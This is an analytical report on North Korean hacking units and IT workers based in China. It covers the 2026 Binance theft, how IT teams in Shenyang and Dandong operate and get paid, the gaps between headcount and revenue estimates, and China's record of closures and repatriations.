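On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Two days later the FBI blamed North Korea and linked the theft to TraderTraitor, according to *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* (Radcliffe, 2026). The FBI also published a list of cryptocurrency addresses the thieves were using. These addresses identify accounts on a blockchain, the shared public record of transactions, but do not show where the people using them are. As of early December 2026, no investigator appears to have publicly placed any of the thieves in China.

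Evidence from the break-in has not shown where the hackers were. Binance first traced the breach to an engineer's laptop and then found "additional points of breach", according to Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. The attackers also used a mechanism that destroyed their tools and traces as they went, which made the investigation harder.

The stolen money does lead towards China. The blockchain analysis firm Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 digital wallets. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security firm DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor immediately hands the money to Chinese launderers in return for a lump sum or a percentage. In his view, people who think they are watching North Koreans move the funds are really watching the launderers. If he is right, the transactions may help the police find criminals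 in China, but the police will learn little from them about where the hackers were.

There is one hint that somebody left North Korea. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) cites an April report on other recent attacks, in which researchers thought the hackers had met some of their targets face to face. A hired foreigner could have attended those meetings, though, and the article does not name a country.

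Most of the methods used in other large thefts work from anywhere with a decent internet connection. Before the theft of about $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin in 2024, a member of TraderTraitor posed as a recruiter on LinkedIn and persuaded an employee of Ginco, a company that stored cryptocurrency for the exchange, to open infected files as part of a fake job test. The MSMT reports that the group then used Ginco's network to alter DMM Bitcoin's payment requests, but does not say where the hackers were.

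The clearest recent sign of hacking work inside China involves Chinese citizens. The MSMT reports that between 2020 and 2022 Ye Dinrong and Tan Yongzhi, who worked for a technology company in Shenzhen, helped North Korean hackers plan cryptocurrency thefts. They also obtained false identity documents and laundered the proceeds. They did far more than change money for strangers, but they could have done all of it over the internet with partners in Pyongyang.

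### How this compares with the evidence on IT workers

The current evidence for hacking units in China is far weaker than the evidence for IT workers. The MSMT estimates how many IT workers are in China, names their companies and some of the workers, and marks two of their workplaces on maps. Some of its information dates from 2025. It gives no comparable headcount or address in any Chinese city for the RGB's hacking units. The most recent well-documented case of an alleged RGB hacker living in a Chinese city is still Park's, and his stay ended more than twelve years ago.

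There are a few more recent connections. The director of the gambling-website team in Dandong has ties to the RGB. IT workers at an animation company in Dalian had contact with known hackers and shared many facilitators with them, including a Chinese citizen who lent his identity for online accounts. The MSMT also states that hackers sent abroad commonly work under the names of front companies, as IT workers do. Any who are in China could therefore look much like an ordinary IT delegation to a neighbour or a local police officer.

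A few hackers may well be working in Shenyang, Dandong or Dalian today, but the public evidence is too thin to say how many, or to name a building where the Chinese police could find them. The evidence could be thin even if hackers were there, because they try to leave as few records as possible, and a government that had located a hacking team might prefer to watch it quietly. IT workers are easier to find because they have to apply for jobs, open accounts and talk to clients, which leaves records that companies and governments can trace. But the RGB has less reason to send people abroad than it had in the early 2000s, now that North Korea has a better internet connection and Chinese launderers will handle the money.

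## How does an IT team work from Shenyang or Dandong?

The evidence on several North Korean IT teams is good enough to piece together how they work, though no public source follows a single team from crossing the border to getting paid. Most of the detail concerns two organizations. Kyonghung Information Technology Exchange builds gambling websites in Fengcheng, a small city within Dandong, and Korea Mangyongdae Computer Technology Corporation has teams in both Shenyang and Dandong. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's October 2025 report describes both, and American court cases cover the part of the work done in the United States.

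### Arrival and housing

The workers' entry into China is the least documented step. The MSMT published the passport details of 14 people at Korea Mangyongdae, but not their visas or the jobs they claimed they would be doing. Five of the passports belong to men born in 1993. Their passport numbers differ by no more than five and they all expire on the same day, so North Korea probably issued or renewed them together for a group it was posting abroad. Chinese border police could easily spot such a group, but a group of factory workers might have similar documents.

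A factory is good cover for an IT team. The Kyonghung team lives in the dormitory of a clothing factory with about 1,200 employees, 800 of them North Korean. A visitor would probably take the team's 15 members for garment workers, though it is not known whether the factory recorded them as such. Korea Mangyongdae's Dandong address is also a factory, which makes tempered glass. Its Shenyang address is an apartment in Yuhong District.

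Whoever houses a team has the best chance of noticing what it does. The men spend their days at computers rather than on the factory floor, and those with American clients may have to work through the night. Chinese law also requires a foreigner who stays outside a hotel, or the host, to register with the local police within 24 hours, so the police in Fengcheng should have a record of everyone in the dormitory unless somebody broke that rule.

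The record might list the programmers as garment workers, but China would still have a duty to send them home. A police officer who knew only that 800 North Koreans earned wages at the factory would know enough to act.

Inside the dormitory, the Kyonghung team is organised like a small software firm. Its director, Kim Kwang Myong, finds the contracts and manages the developers, who work in groups of four and share their code online. Some teams abroad also have an officer from the Ministry of State Security, who reinforces the official ideology and tries to prevent defections.

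### Borrowed and forged identities

Kyonghung's workers usually present themselves online as Chinese freelancers who charge low rates. The MSMT found that they put their own photographs on images of real Chinese identity cards and often claimed the card owner's career as their own. One developer, Chon Kwon Uk, had a forged card and a LinkedIn profile in the name of "Lai We Wang".

A picture of a forged card may convince a client abroad, but it is less useful in China, where banks and phone companies have to check their customers' identities. The team therefore also uses accounts that belong to real people. One of its developers had a Chinese phone number registered to someone else, and the team took payments through a Bank of China account in a Chinese name. People who lend their accounts know that someone else is using them, even if they don't know the user is North Korean. A bank or phone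 company would probably miss one borrowed account, but several in use at the same dormitory would be easier to spot.

Korea Mangyongdae's workers claimed many more nationalities, with accounts on freelance and payment platforms as Argentines, Mexicans, Americans, Bosnians, Vietnamese, Egyptians, Colombians, Romanians and Serbs. Since 2023, North Korean IT workers in general have also often posed as Ukrainians. One MSMT member state thinks this is because Western companies want to help Ukrainians after Russia's invasion. Brokers in Ukraine sell sets of accounts for about $120 to $160, so a new identity costs much less than a worker can earn with it in a week.

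A Chinese landlord or policeman would see almost none of this. The platforms and foreign clients are the ones who can compare a profile with the person behind it.

### The work

The MSMT lists jobs that 13 Korea Mangyongdae workers held, nearly all for American clients. Most paid between $30 and $50 an hour. A 40-hour week at $35 an hour comes to about $6,000 a month. Each worker is supposed to bring in $10,000 a month, which helps explain why many of them held more than one job.

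Hwang Jong Hyok, for example, worked 40 hours a week at $40 an hour as a Colombian called "jimmy" and 30 hours a week at $30 an hour as an Argentine called "sebastian". Each job lasted between one and two years. If the jobs overlapped, he was working 70 hours a week and earning about $10,800 a month, just over the quota.

The team's income fell from about $1.5 million in 2022 to $1 million in 2023 and $350,000 in the first half of 2024. If the same 13 people worked throughout, the monthly average per worker dropped from about $9,600 to $6,400 and then $4,500. Payment platforms may have caused some of the fall, since they closed many North Korean workers' accounts in this period and delayed or blocked their wages. The team may also have shrunk, or found clients who do not appear in the records.

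Kyonghung's income is more regular, because a client who pays $5,000 for a gambling website then pays $2,000 to $5,000 a month for maintenance. The team has also made money by selling personal data that its workers copied from clients' databases, and by helping criminal groups move gambling sites up the search results. Running a gambling business is a crime in mainland China, so the police there have their own reasons to investigate the team's customers, and that could lead them to the dormitory.

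Some of the employers are Chinese. In October and November 2023, workers from Korea Mangyongdae used fraud to get jobs with a regional hospital network in China. The MSMT warns that this put the network's medical systems and patient data at risk, but it does not name the hospitals or report that the workers stole anything. The Mangyongdae team has also sought contracts with other Chinese companies, some in sensitive industries.

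The hospital network was in much the same position as the American companies that hire these workers, but it had a better chance of catching them because it could have asked the applicants to come in and show their original identity cards. An accent might not have revealed that they were North Korean, since many Chinese citizens in the northeast are ethnic Koreans.

### Laptops in the client's country, and Kejia Wang's trips to China

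An American company that hires a remote worker often sends him a laptop and expects him to use it in the United States. The team in China therefore needs someone in the United States to receive the laptop and keep it running while the worker controls it from abroad. A home with many such laptops is called a laptop farm.

Kejia Wang of New Jersey travelled to Shenyang and Dandong twice in 2023 to discuss a fraudulent remote IT worker scheme with people there, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026). One was a former classmate who Wang knew was from North Korea. Wang went on to manage the American side of the scheme, supervising at least five people who together kept hundreds of company computers in their homes.

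The scheme used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, and it brought in over $5 million. Wang and five other American facilitators received nearly $700,000 of that, or about 14 percent. Someone overseas also used one of the scheme's laptops to take restricted technical data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Wang pleaded guilty in September 2025, and a judge later sentenced him to nine years in prison.

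His guilty plea is stronger evidence than an untested charge. It confirms that people involved in the scheme were in Shenyang and Dandong in 2023, but it does not identify their company or the state body behind them. When the Justice Department announced the original charges in June 2025, it also named six Chinese and two Taiwanese defendants, all of whom were still at large in April 2026. The announcement did not place any of them in a particular Chinese city.

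The Chinese police could have noticed little about Wang. The border authorities would have had a record of his visits, but an American visiting an old classmate would have looked suspicious only to somebody who already knew what the classmate did for a living.

A team's dependence on people like Wang is a weakness. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian facilitator, had supported at least 300 North Korean IT workers when he was arrested in Poland in 2024. According to the MSMT, workers soon lost jobs at two or more American companies because they could no longer use his laptop farms.

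The teams have since begun to outsource more of their work. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports an FBI warning that they hire freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria to do entire jobs for a fraction of the salary. They also pay Americans to appear in interviews and take drug tests for them. A North Korean in Shenyang may now spend part of his day managing other people's work, which would look even more like an ordinary office job to his neighbours.

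### Payday

A worker's pay usually passes through several accounts before it reaches his superiors. In Wang's scheme, American employers paid into the accounts of shell companies that he and another facilitator had set up, and much of the money then went to their partners overseas. Other workers in China used an American-registered company, Guanghe Technology Development LLC, to win contracts with a Serbian firm and collect the pay at a US bank.

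In China the money often lands in accounts under other people's names. The MSMT lists about a dozen accounts that another team, Shenyang Geumpungri Network Technology, controlled at six Chinese banks. This team's address is also in Yuhong District. The list has mistakes. One card appears twice, some numbers seem to be missing their last digits, and one entry has the format of a Chinese identity number. A bank could still trace most of the accounts, but the errors suggest that nobody checked the list carefully before publication.

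North Korean bankers then collect and move the money. Yu Pu Ung works in Shenyang for Tanchon Commercial Bank, which is on the UN sanctions list. In late 2023 he processed nearly $4 million in payments for North Koreans, including an IT worker from the 313 General Bureau, which oversees North Korea's IT strategy. In January 2025 he helped launder the earnings of another team, Ryugyong. The passport listed for him expired in September 2022, though he may have renewed it.

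Others do similar work. The 313 General Bureau's representatives in Dandong and Yanji, a city in the Yanbian region, cash out cryptocurrency through Chinese accomplices. Kim Sang Man, who represents the IT company Chinyong in Vladivostok, has helped pay the salaries of workers in Shenyang. Geumpungri is a Chinyong subsidiary, so some of those salaries may have gone to its staff.

Kyonghung sends much of its revenue to its parent in North Korea every month. How the money crosses the border is less clear. It could go as cash or goods, or the parent could spend it in China.

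Banks have a better chance of noticing these payments than anyone else in China. The account holder may be a local person with a modest income who starts receiving regular transfers from strangers and passes them on within days. But Yu used cards from at least 15 banks, so each saw only a small part of his business. UnionPay, which runs the card network, or the central bank could more easily connect the activity across banks.

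### The documented teams

Earlier teams often hid behind a Chinese company. *The Fake IT Worker Triangle* (Sherman, 2025), drawing on reports by the UN Panel of Experts, describes how a local citizen would head the company in name while North Korean developers ran it and paid for the cover. One member state told the Panel that IT workers abroad were earning $3,000 to $5,000 a month at the time.

The best-known example is Yanbian Silverstar Network Technology, in a region of Jilin province with a large ethnic Korean population. North Koreans set it up, though it passed for a Chinese IT firm, and its chief executive also represented the state-run Korea Computer Center in Yanbian. The United States sanctioned Silverstar in 2018. Its sister company in Vladivostok had a Russian as its nominal head. The Korea Computer Center also set up Dandong Haotong Commercial Trade. Chinese companies must register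 their officers with the authorities, so officials could have investigated these firms more easily than a team in a rented apartment.

| Team | Parent body | Place | Work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyonghung Information Technology Exchange | Office 39, through Kyonghung Trading Bureau | Clothing factory dormitory in Fengcheng, Dandong | Gambling websites, sale of personal data | MSMT |
| Korea Mangyongdae Computer Technology Corporation | Ministry of Atomic Energy Industry, through the 607 Management Office | Apartment in Shenyang; glass factory in Dandong | Programming for mostly American clients; jobs at a Chinese hospital network | MSMT |
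| Shenyang Geumpungri Network Technology | Chinyong Information Technology Cooperation Company | Yuhong District, Shenyang | IT work of an unspecified kind | MSMT |
| Dalian Shepherd Boy Animation Studio | Unknown | Studio and separate corporate office in Dalian | Animation for foreign companies | 38 North; MSMT |
| Ryugyong Technology Company | Munitions Industry Department, through the 75 Guidance Bureau | China, city unknown | Remote jobs at foreign companies; buying drone parts | MSMT |
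| Yanbian Silverstar Network Technology | Linked to the Korea Computer Center | Yanbian, Jilin province | IT work under a Chinese company's name | UN Panel of Experts, in Sherman |

Of these teams, the evidence is strongest for Kyonghung and Korea Mangyongdae, because the MSMT gives names, addresses and accounts that the Chinese police could check. It is weaker for Geumpungri, for which there is an address and a list of accounts but no published description of its projects. The MSMT also names a State Informatization Bureau delegation in China, but little else about it is public.

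The animation studio was discovered by accident, after somebody in North Korea set up a cloud storage server incorrectly and left its files open to outsiders. Analysts at 38 North found animation work for HBO Max, Amazon and several Japanese studios, along with instructions and comments from Chinese people. An MSMT member state then used the files to find the studio in Dalian.

The studio dates from 2016 and had a page on BOSS Zhipin, a Chinese recruitment website. A local official could have found it with an ordinary search, but would have needed to visit or see its files to learn who was doing the drawing. The foreign companies may not have known who the animators were, since the animators concealed their nationality and some of the work probably reached the studio through Chinese middlemen.

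Ryugyong has operated in China since at least 2012. In 2025 its workers used at least two false identities to hold jobs at more than eight companies in the United States, Canada, India, the Netherlands and Ireland. North Koreans at the company also tried to buy drone parts, including propellers, batteries and cameras, and had shipping lists for precision bearings. Many of these goods are ordinary, but a supplier or customs officer might wonder why a software company wanted them.

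### The charges and sanctions of October 2026

In its October 2026 charges, the Justice Department (2026) listed ten "China-based" defendants, including Sun Sheng Ming, Han Guo Bin and Jin Long, but did not say which cities they were in. The court has sealed the names of two more defendants, and the other two are Americans whom the FBI arrested.

The ten people's Chinese-sounding names do not establish their nationality, because North Koreans in China often use Chinese identities. Greig writes that those charged included both Chinese and North Korean nationals. Nationality matters because Beijing's duty to send people home covers only the North Koreans.

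Prosecutors say the scheme earned about $3 million from more than 70 companies between 2019 and mid-2025. That is roughly $40,000 a month, which four workers would earn if they met the $10,000 quota. Either most of the ten defendants were helpers or part-time workers, or the investigators traced only some of the money. An American who ran a shell company for the scheme but has not been charged allegedly sent packages to China. Chinese customs could inspect few parts of such a scheme other than parcels, but there is no public account of what these contained. No court has tested the charges.

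The sanctions that the US Treasury announced on 28 October 2026 appear to name nobody in China. They cover ten people and one organisation. Eight of the people are North Korean (Sokolin, 2026, *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals*). The other two are Russians accused of laundering cryptocurrency for North Koreans who worked in Russia (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). *Treasury Sanctions 10 People and One Entity* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of the announcement, also places the targets in Russia and North Korea.

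The United States had already acted against people in China. The Treasury sanctioned Yu Pu Ung, the Shenyang banker, in March 2024. In January 2025 the Justice Department (2025) charged two North Koreans, Jin Sung-Il and Pak Jin-Song, who the MSMT says were living in China.

### Strider's 35 companies

In May 2025 Strider, an American firm that sells intelligence on state-backed threats, published a much longer list of suspects. It started with Liaoning China Trade Industry, which the US Treasury had already sanctioned for shipping IT equipment to Department 53. Department 53, part of North Korea's Ministry of National Defense, trades arms and also earns money from software. Strider then found 35 other Chinese companies with "organizational and personal connections" to Liaoning China Trade.

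Such connections usually mean that two companies share an owner, a director or a parent company. They can expose a real network, because people who evade sanctions often spread their business over several firms. But the same businessman may own one company that trades with North Korea and another that has nothing to do with it. One of the companies Strider names, Dandong Deyun Trading, is in Dandong, but the others include a trading company in Guangzhou, in the far south, and a mining company.

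Strider claims only that the 35 companies "could" be supporting Department 53. Its announcement does not connect any of them to a particular IT worker, payment or shipment. Even the case against Liaoning China Trade concerns equipment, so it does not show that the company housed or employed a North Korean team. Strider also sells tools for finding links like these, which gives it a commercial reason to make them sound important.

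A Chinese investigator could use the list to check the companies' bank transfers, customs records and staff. Without such evidence, it would be wrong to count the 35 companies as fronts for IT workers. The address of the clothing factory in Fengcheng is much stronger evidence, because the police could go there and ask the people in the dormitory what they do.

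## How many IT workers are in China?

China had 1,000 to 1,500 North Korean IT workers in early 2025, according to the MSMT, and there appears to be no newer public count. The two best-documented teams, Kyonghung and Korea Mangyongdae, have about 30 known members between them. If a typical team has 10 to 15 people, the total would be roughly 70 to 150 teams, most of which nobody has publicly identified. The MSMT calls its count conservative, and its estimate of the workers' earnings also suggests the count is too low.

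### The estimates side by side

| Date | Number | Whom it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3,000 | IT workers abroad | One MSMT member state |
| 2023 | 3,000 to 10,000 | IT workers abroad | UN Panel of Experts |
| Early 2025 | 1,000 to 2,000 | IT workers abroad | MSMT |
| Early 2025 | 1,000 to 1,500 | IT workers in China | MSMT |
| Published September 2026 | 20,000 to 70,000 | North Korean labourers of all kinds in China | MSMT |

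Outside China, the MSMT counted 150 to 300 IT workers in Russia, 20 to 40 in Laos and a few dozen at most in four African countries. It had no number for Cambodia. On these figures, roughly 80 to 85 percent of the IT workers abroad were in China.

The number of IT workers abroad has probably fallen since 2021, because North Korea brought many home during and after the Covid-19 pandemic, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. The fall in the table seems steep, but the estimates come from different sources and may not be comparable. The member state said only that there "may" have been 3,000 in 2021, and the Panel's highest figure was more than three times its lowest. A member state also told the MSMT that North Korea had kept increasing the number of IT teams it sends abroad, though the number of workers could still have fallen if the teams got smaller.

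### IT workers and other labourers

IT workers are a small part of the North Korean workforce in China. They would make up 7.5 percent of it if there were 1,500 of them among 20,000 labourers, and 1.4 percent if there were 1,000 among 70,000. Many of the other labourers work in clothing factories and seafood plants.

North Korean labourers also earn far less than IT workers. The MSMT estimates that a labourer in Russia generates about $7,500 in wages a year, and that labourers in China may earn as little as a fifth of what they would in Russia. An IT worker who meets his quota of $10,000 a month brings in more in one month than a labourer in Russia does in a year.

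Press reports sometimes confuse IT workers with all North Koreans working abroad. In March 2024 the UN Panel of Experts estimated that 100,000 North Koreans were working in 40 countries and earning about $500 million a year. 38 North's *Beyond the Blanket Ban* (2025) points out that the $500 million excluded revenue from IT work. Flare's study of IT workers cited both figures and listed information technology among the industries they covered. Tom's Hardware, reporting on Flare's study, described a "100,000-strong army" of fake IT workers who earned $500 million. The 100,000 figure is at least ten times the Panel's estimate for IT workers, and the $500 million came from other kinds of work.

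### Do the headcount and the revenue agree?

The MSMT also estimates that 450 to 1,200 IT workers were inside North Korea in early 2025. Adding them to the estimates for other countries gives roughly 1,600 to 3,100 people worldwide. At the MSMT's average of $10,000 a month, they would gross about $190 million to $370 million a year. But the MSMT estimates IT workers earned $350 million to $800 million in 2024. The two ranges overlap only between $350 million and about $370 million, which would require about 3,000 workers.

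The average worker would have had to bring in these amounts each month to reach the MSMT's revenue figures:

| Revenue in 2024 | With 1,600 workers | With 3,100 workers |
|---|---|---|
| $350 million | $18,200 | $9,400 |
| $800 million | $41,700 | $21,500 |

American officials favour the higher revenue figure. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*, from March 2026, gives revenue of "nearly $800 million in 2024" with no lower bound. This may not independently confirm the figure, because the United States belongs to the MSMT. According to Flare, a 2022 US advisory said that an IT worker may earn more than $300,000 a year. Even with the highest headcount, the average worker would have to earn nearly that much for the Treasury's figure to be right.

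Higher earnings per worker could close the gap, but the evidence for them is weak. One member of a team in Laos, posing as a Ukrainian, probably earned more than €200,000 from a European manufacturer in about a year, but an average should already include people like him. The MSMT cites two news articles for its $10,000 average, whereas many of its other figures come from member governments. The average is also the same as the minimum quota, so the articles may have reported what workers had to earn instead of what they did earn.

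Records from individual teams suggest that each worker brings in about $10,000 a month or less. Korea Mangyongdae's income averaged about $9,600 a month per known worker in 2022, and less than half that by early 2024. Another team in Laos, which worked for a front company called Sangsin, probably earned over $1.2 million between March 2023 and June 2024, or about $75,000 a month. The MSMT names seven people on this team, which works out to about $10,700 a month each, or less if there were others. Some jobs in Russia pay much less. A contract with a company in Vladivostok promised 25 IT workers an average salary of at least $1,200 a month. Investigators may have missed some of these teams' income, but these records give no reason to think that the typical worker earns $20,000 a month.

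Timing explains a little of the gap. The revenue estimate covers 2024, while the headcount is for early 2025, after China had sent some IT workers home. But earning $800 million at $10,000 a month each would have taken about 6,700 workers. For timing to explain the whole gap, more than half of them would have had to stop work within about a year.

The revenue estimate might also include money from theft, extortion or the sale of stolen data. In its list of cryptocurrency thefts in 2024, the MSMT attributes about $23 million to IT workers, and the disputed BTCTurk theft would add $55 million. People who were probably IT workers also took $62.5 million from the game Munchables, but they returned almost all of it. Even together, these thefts total about $140 million, far too little to explain revenue of $800 million. Extortion and sales of stolen data are harder to quantify.

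Most likely, the count missed some workers and revenue was nearer $350 million than $800 million. The MSMT describes its headcount as "conservative" and supported by a wide body of reliable evidence, so it may well omit teams that governments only suspect exist. At $10,000 a month each, it would take about 2,900 workers to earn $350 million in a year. If China's share of them were the same as in the MSMT's estimates, about 1,400 to 1,800 would be in China. Revenue of $800 million would imply 3,200 to 4,200 workers in China, but the MSMT would then have missed more than half of them.

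Older UN estimates are more consistent with each other. Fortune (2025) reported a UN estimate that the scheme had generated $250 million to $600 million a year since 2018. If 3,000 workers earned the lower amount, each averaged about $6,900 a month, and if 10,000 earned the higher amount, each averaged $5,000. Those averages are close to what the records of individual teams show, but the ranges are so wide that some agreement was almost certain.

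The MSMT's later estimate for overseas workers of every kind also makes $800 million from IT work in 2024 look too high. The MSMT puts their total earnings for the North Korean government at $450 million to $800 million in 2025, which appears to include IT work. On its figures, the 15,000 to 30,000 labourers in Russia would have generated about $110 million to $225 million in wages. The rest must come from tens of thousands of labourers in China and the IT workers abroad. The 2024 figure could still be right, because it also includes IT workers inside North Korea and earnings may have differed between the two years, but those in North Korea would have had to earn a large part of it.

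38 North praised the MSMT's October 2025 report for describing the scale and revenue of IT work more concretely than the broad ranges in government advisories, but did not comment on the mismatch between the report's worker count and its revenue figure. The range 38 North gives for typical earnings, $3,500 to $10,000 a month, makes the mismatch worse. At the midpoint, $6,750, the MSMT's 1,600 to 3,100 workers would gross only about $130 million to $250 million a year.

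38 North found that the report describes many separate payments and laundering methods but does not show how they connect or where the money ends up. Outsiders therefore cannot check the revenue estimate by tracing the payments. 38 North also worried that governments with few resources would struggle to piece the cases together and might misinterpret them.

### Arrivals and departures since 2019

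North Korea closed its border early in the pandemic, soon after the December 2019 repatriation deadline, so many of its workers could not get home. NK News' *North Koreans continue to work abroad in violation of UN sanctions* described a draft Panel report that found Chinese and Russian companies had employed a "significant number" of North Koreans throughout 2020 and 2021. Without the border closure, North Korea might have brought home some of the 3,000 IT workers thought to be abroad in 2021.

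The MSMT estimates that 10,000 to 20,000 North Korean labourers left China between 2023 and 2025, and that about 10,000 arrived between January 2025 and January 2026. It expects the number of labourers in China to grow. These figures cover every kind of work, so they do not show whether the number of IT workers rose or fell.

Some IT workers only pass through China, so a count could include people in transit. In late 2024, for example, members of the Sangsin team moved there from Laos, almost certainly on their way home to North Korea.

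The most specific report of new IT workers in China comes from Daily NK, which cited one anonymous source in the country. In late August 2025, about 100 men in their 20s and 30s reportedly crossed from Sinuiju to Dandong to develop apps and manage websites. They had trained in Pyongyang and waited months for the order to leave. The source said they were the first relatively large group of IT workers sent to Dandong since the pandemic. IT workers usually enter China in groups of about ten and settle in Shenyang or Jilin province. Most avoid Dandong because the authorities there closely watch North Korean officials and labourers.

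If the report is accurate, this one group would have added 7 to 10 percent to the MSMT's count for China. But the story is inconsistent about the group's size. Daily NK writes that the workers divided into "roughly ten groups of 15", which would be 150 people, not 100. The timing is also surprising, because the MSMT reported that IT workers were having trouble entering China as of July 2025. China may have made an exception or relaxed its controls, and trouble getting in could explain why the men waited so long. The dispatch is plausible, but a single anonymous source is not enough to establish it.

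Daily NK also reported that about 200 workers took buses from Sinuiju to Dandong on 12 April 2026. The report was about labourers in general, so it is not evidence of another IT deployment.

Russia could soon host a larger share of the IT workers abroad. The MSMT thought 350 to 1,800 more might go there in 2025, and the planned placements it lists by company add up to about 400. If 1,800 had arrived and the number in China had stayed the same, Russia would have overtaken China. These were plans and do not show how many people went.

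### The buildings in Sinuiju

Some IT workers use China's internet without living in China. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) describes the MSMT's finding that a North Korean company leased a building in Sinuiju, just across the river from Dandong, after it became harder to get workers into China. Workers there can use Chinese internet and earn foreign currency. The MSMT had already published images of several likely IT worker facilities in Sinuiju, along with others in Rason and around Pyongyang, but it did not say how many people worked in each.

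It isn't clear how the building in Sinuiju connects to the Chinese network. If its traffic reaches the internet through a Chinese provider, a US freelance platform would see a Chinese internet address and might conclude that a worker in the building was in Dandong. An estimate based on login records could then include him among the IT workers in China, although a count of people who had crossed the border would not.

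Border and residence records may instead undercount the IT workers in China. Greig reports that one North Korean IT company sought Chinese residency permits for its workers by presenting them as employees of a trading company. Others tried to bring programmers in as garment workers.

The available headcounts do not show how far the work has moved back to North Korea. The 2021 estimate put 1,000 IT workers inside the country, within the MSMT's range of 450 to 1,200 for early 2025. But the building in Sinuiju fits the MSMT's account of growing capacity at home.

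If 300 programmers moved from Dandong across the border to Sinuiju, the number of North Korean IT workers in China would fall by 20 to 30 percent, based on the MSMT's estimate. They could keep the same clients and Chinese bank accounts, and earn as much as before. China could no longer send them home, but their internet provider could still be a Chinese company.

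## What has Beijing done about them?

China has closed North Korean businesses, sent home thousands of workers and reportedly arrested an IT worker for stealing military secrets. It has also let in thousands of new workers, and it has given no sign of acting against four IT teams that another government told it about in 2024. Official documents and reporters at the scene confirm the 2018 closures, but reports of several later expulsions and arrivals rely on anonymous sources.

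| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | China closes the Chilbosan Hotel and other joint ventures | Official order; reporters on the spot |
| 2018 to December 2019 | Many workers leave before the UN deadline | China's report to the UN; a news photograph |
| 2023 to 2025 | 10,000 to 20,000 labourers go home, with IT workers among those who left in 2024 | MSMT |
| 2024 | China receives details of four IT delegations and a banker in Shenyang; no known response | MSMT |
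| September 2024 to February 2025 | Police expel workers from factories in Dandong | Anonymous sources |
| January 2025 to January 2026 | About 10,000 new labourers arrive | MSMT |
| April 2025 | Police in Shenyang arrest an IT worker | Unnamed sources |
| July 2025 | IT workers have trouble entering China | MSMT, quoted by Greig |
| June to July 2026 | About 10,000 more labourers arrive within a month | One anonymous source |

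### The closures of January 2018

China's commerce ministry and the agency that registers companies issued the closure order on 28 September 2017 (MOFCOM 2017). Joint ventures with North Korean partners and companies wholly owned by North Koreans had to close within 120 days of Resolution 2375. By including wholly owned companies, the order went further than the resolution, which mentions only joint ventures and "cooperative entities". But the order didn't apply to Chinese-owned companies that merely employed North Koreans.

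The best-known business to close was the Chilbosan Hotel in Shenyang, where North Korean hackers had allegedly worked. Caixin Global (2017) found in the company register that a North Korean firm owned the hotel jointly with part of the Hongxiang group of Dandong. American prosecutors had charged Hongxiang's owner in 2016. An employee said in October 2017 that the hotel had no plans to close. *Some N.Korean businesses defy China shutdown order* (McMorrow, 2018) reports that the front desk stopped taking reservations for its 154 rooms on 9 January 2018, the day of the deadline. Lu Chao, who studies the border at a government think tank in Liaoning, told McMorrow that the hotel was North Korea's largest foreign investment, at $25 million to $30 million.

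China's state broadcaster reported the closure the same day and connected it with Resolution 2375 (Cui 2018, *Famous DPRK restaurant in northeast China closes down*). The order concerned ownership and did not mention hacking. Any hackers still in the hotel would have had to find other rooms, but the order did not require them to leave China.

Other businesses stayed open by changing owners or by saying their owners were Chinese. The North Korean partner in Songtao Garden, a restaurant in Dandong, transferred all its shares to the Chinese partner in November 2017, and North Korean waitresses were still serving there on the day of the shutdown deadline. Staff at Haedanghwa, a North Korean restaurant chain in Beijing, said the sanctions did not affect it because the owner was Chinese, according to Caixin Global's *North Korean Eateries Still Feasting on Beijing Diners Despite Shutdown Deadline*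 (2018). The waitresses could still lawfully stay because the deadline for sending workers home was almost two years away. IT teams that hide behind a Chinese company could escape a closure order in the same way.

The authorities pursued at least one company that ignored the order. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2018) described an official notice about Pefis, a joint venture in Beijing that had not applied to cancel its registration by the deadline. The city's company regulator revoked its business licence, citing Resolution 2375. This is better evidence of enforcement than a closed restaurant, which might have shut for many reasons.

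Some closures did not last. The Moran Restaurant in Shenyang shut in January 2018 and reopened about eight months later, according to UPI (2018), citing South Korean media. Relations between China and North Korea had improved by then. The restaurant may also have found a Chinese owner, which would have satisfied the commerce ministry's order.

### Sending workers home

In mid-2019, as the December repatriation deadline approached, Daily NK's sources in China said that North Korean workers still in the northeast could no longer go to nearby markets and had to stay in their factories and dormitories. On 21 December, the day before the deadline, the South Korean news agency Yonhap photographed women, apparently North Korean workers, entering the check-in area at Beijing's airport. This fits China's claim that it had already sent home more than half of its North Korean workers during 2018, but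 nobody outside the two governments knows how many were left when the pandemic closed the border.

By the time the border reopened in August 2023, many of the workers' visas had expired. North Korea reportedly wanted to bring them home in stages and send replacements, while China wanted all of them to leave first. Reuters' *Signs of rare unrest among North Korean workers in China, researchers*, from February 2024, cited researchers who said China wanted to send the workers home to comply with UN resolutions and avoid defections, but North Korea wanted to keep up their numbers.

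The best evidence that China sent North Koreans home comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of governments that usually criticise China. The MSMT reports that throughout 2024 China "routinely repatriated" groups of up to a few hundred North Koreans, including IT workers, to reduce the North Korean workforce. It does not say how many were IT workers or which teams they came from. It later estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 North Korean labourers of all kinds left between 2023 and 2025, and described their repatriation as temporary.

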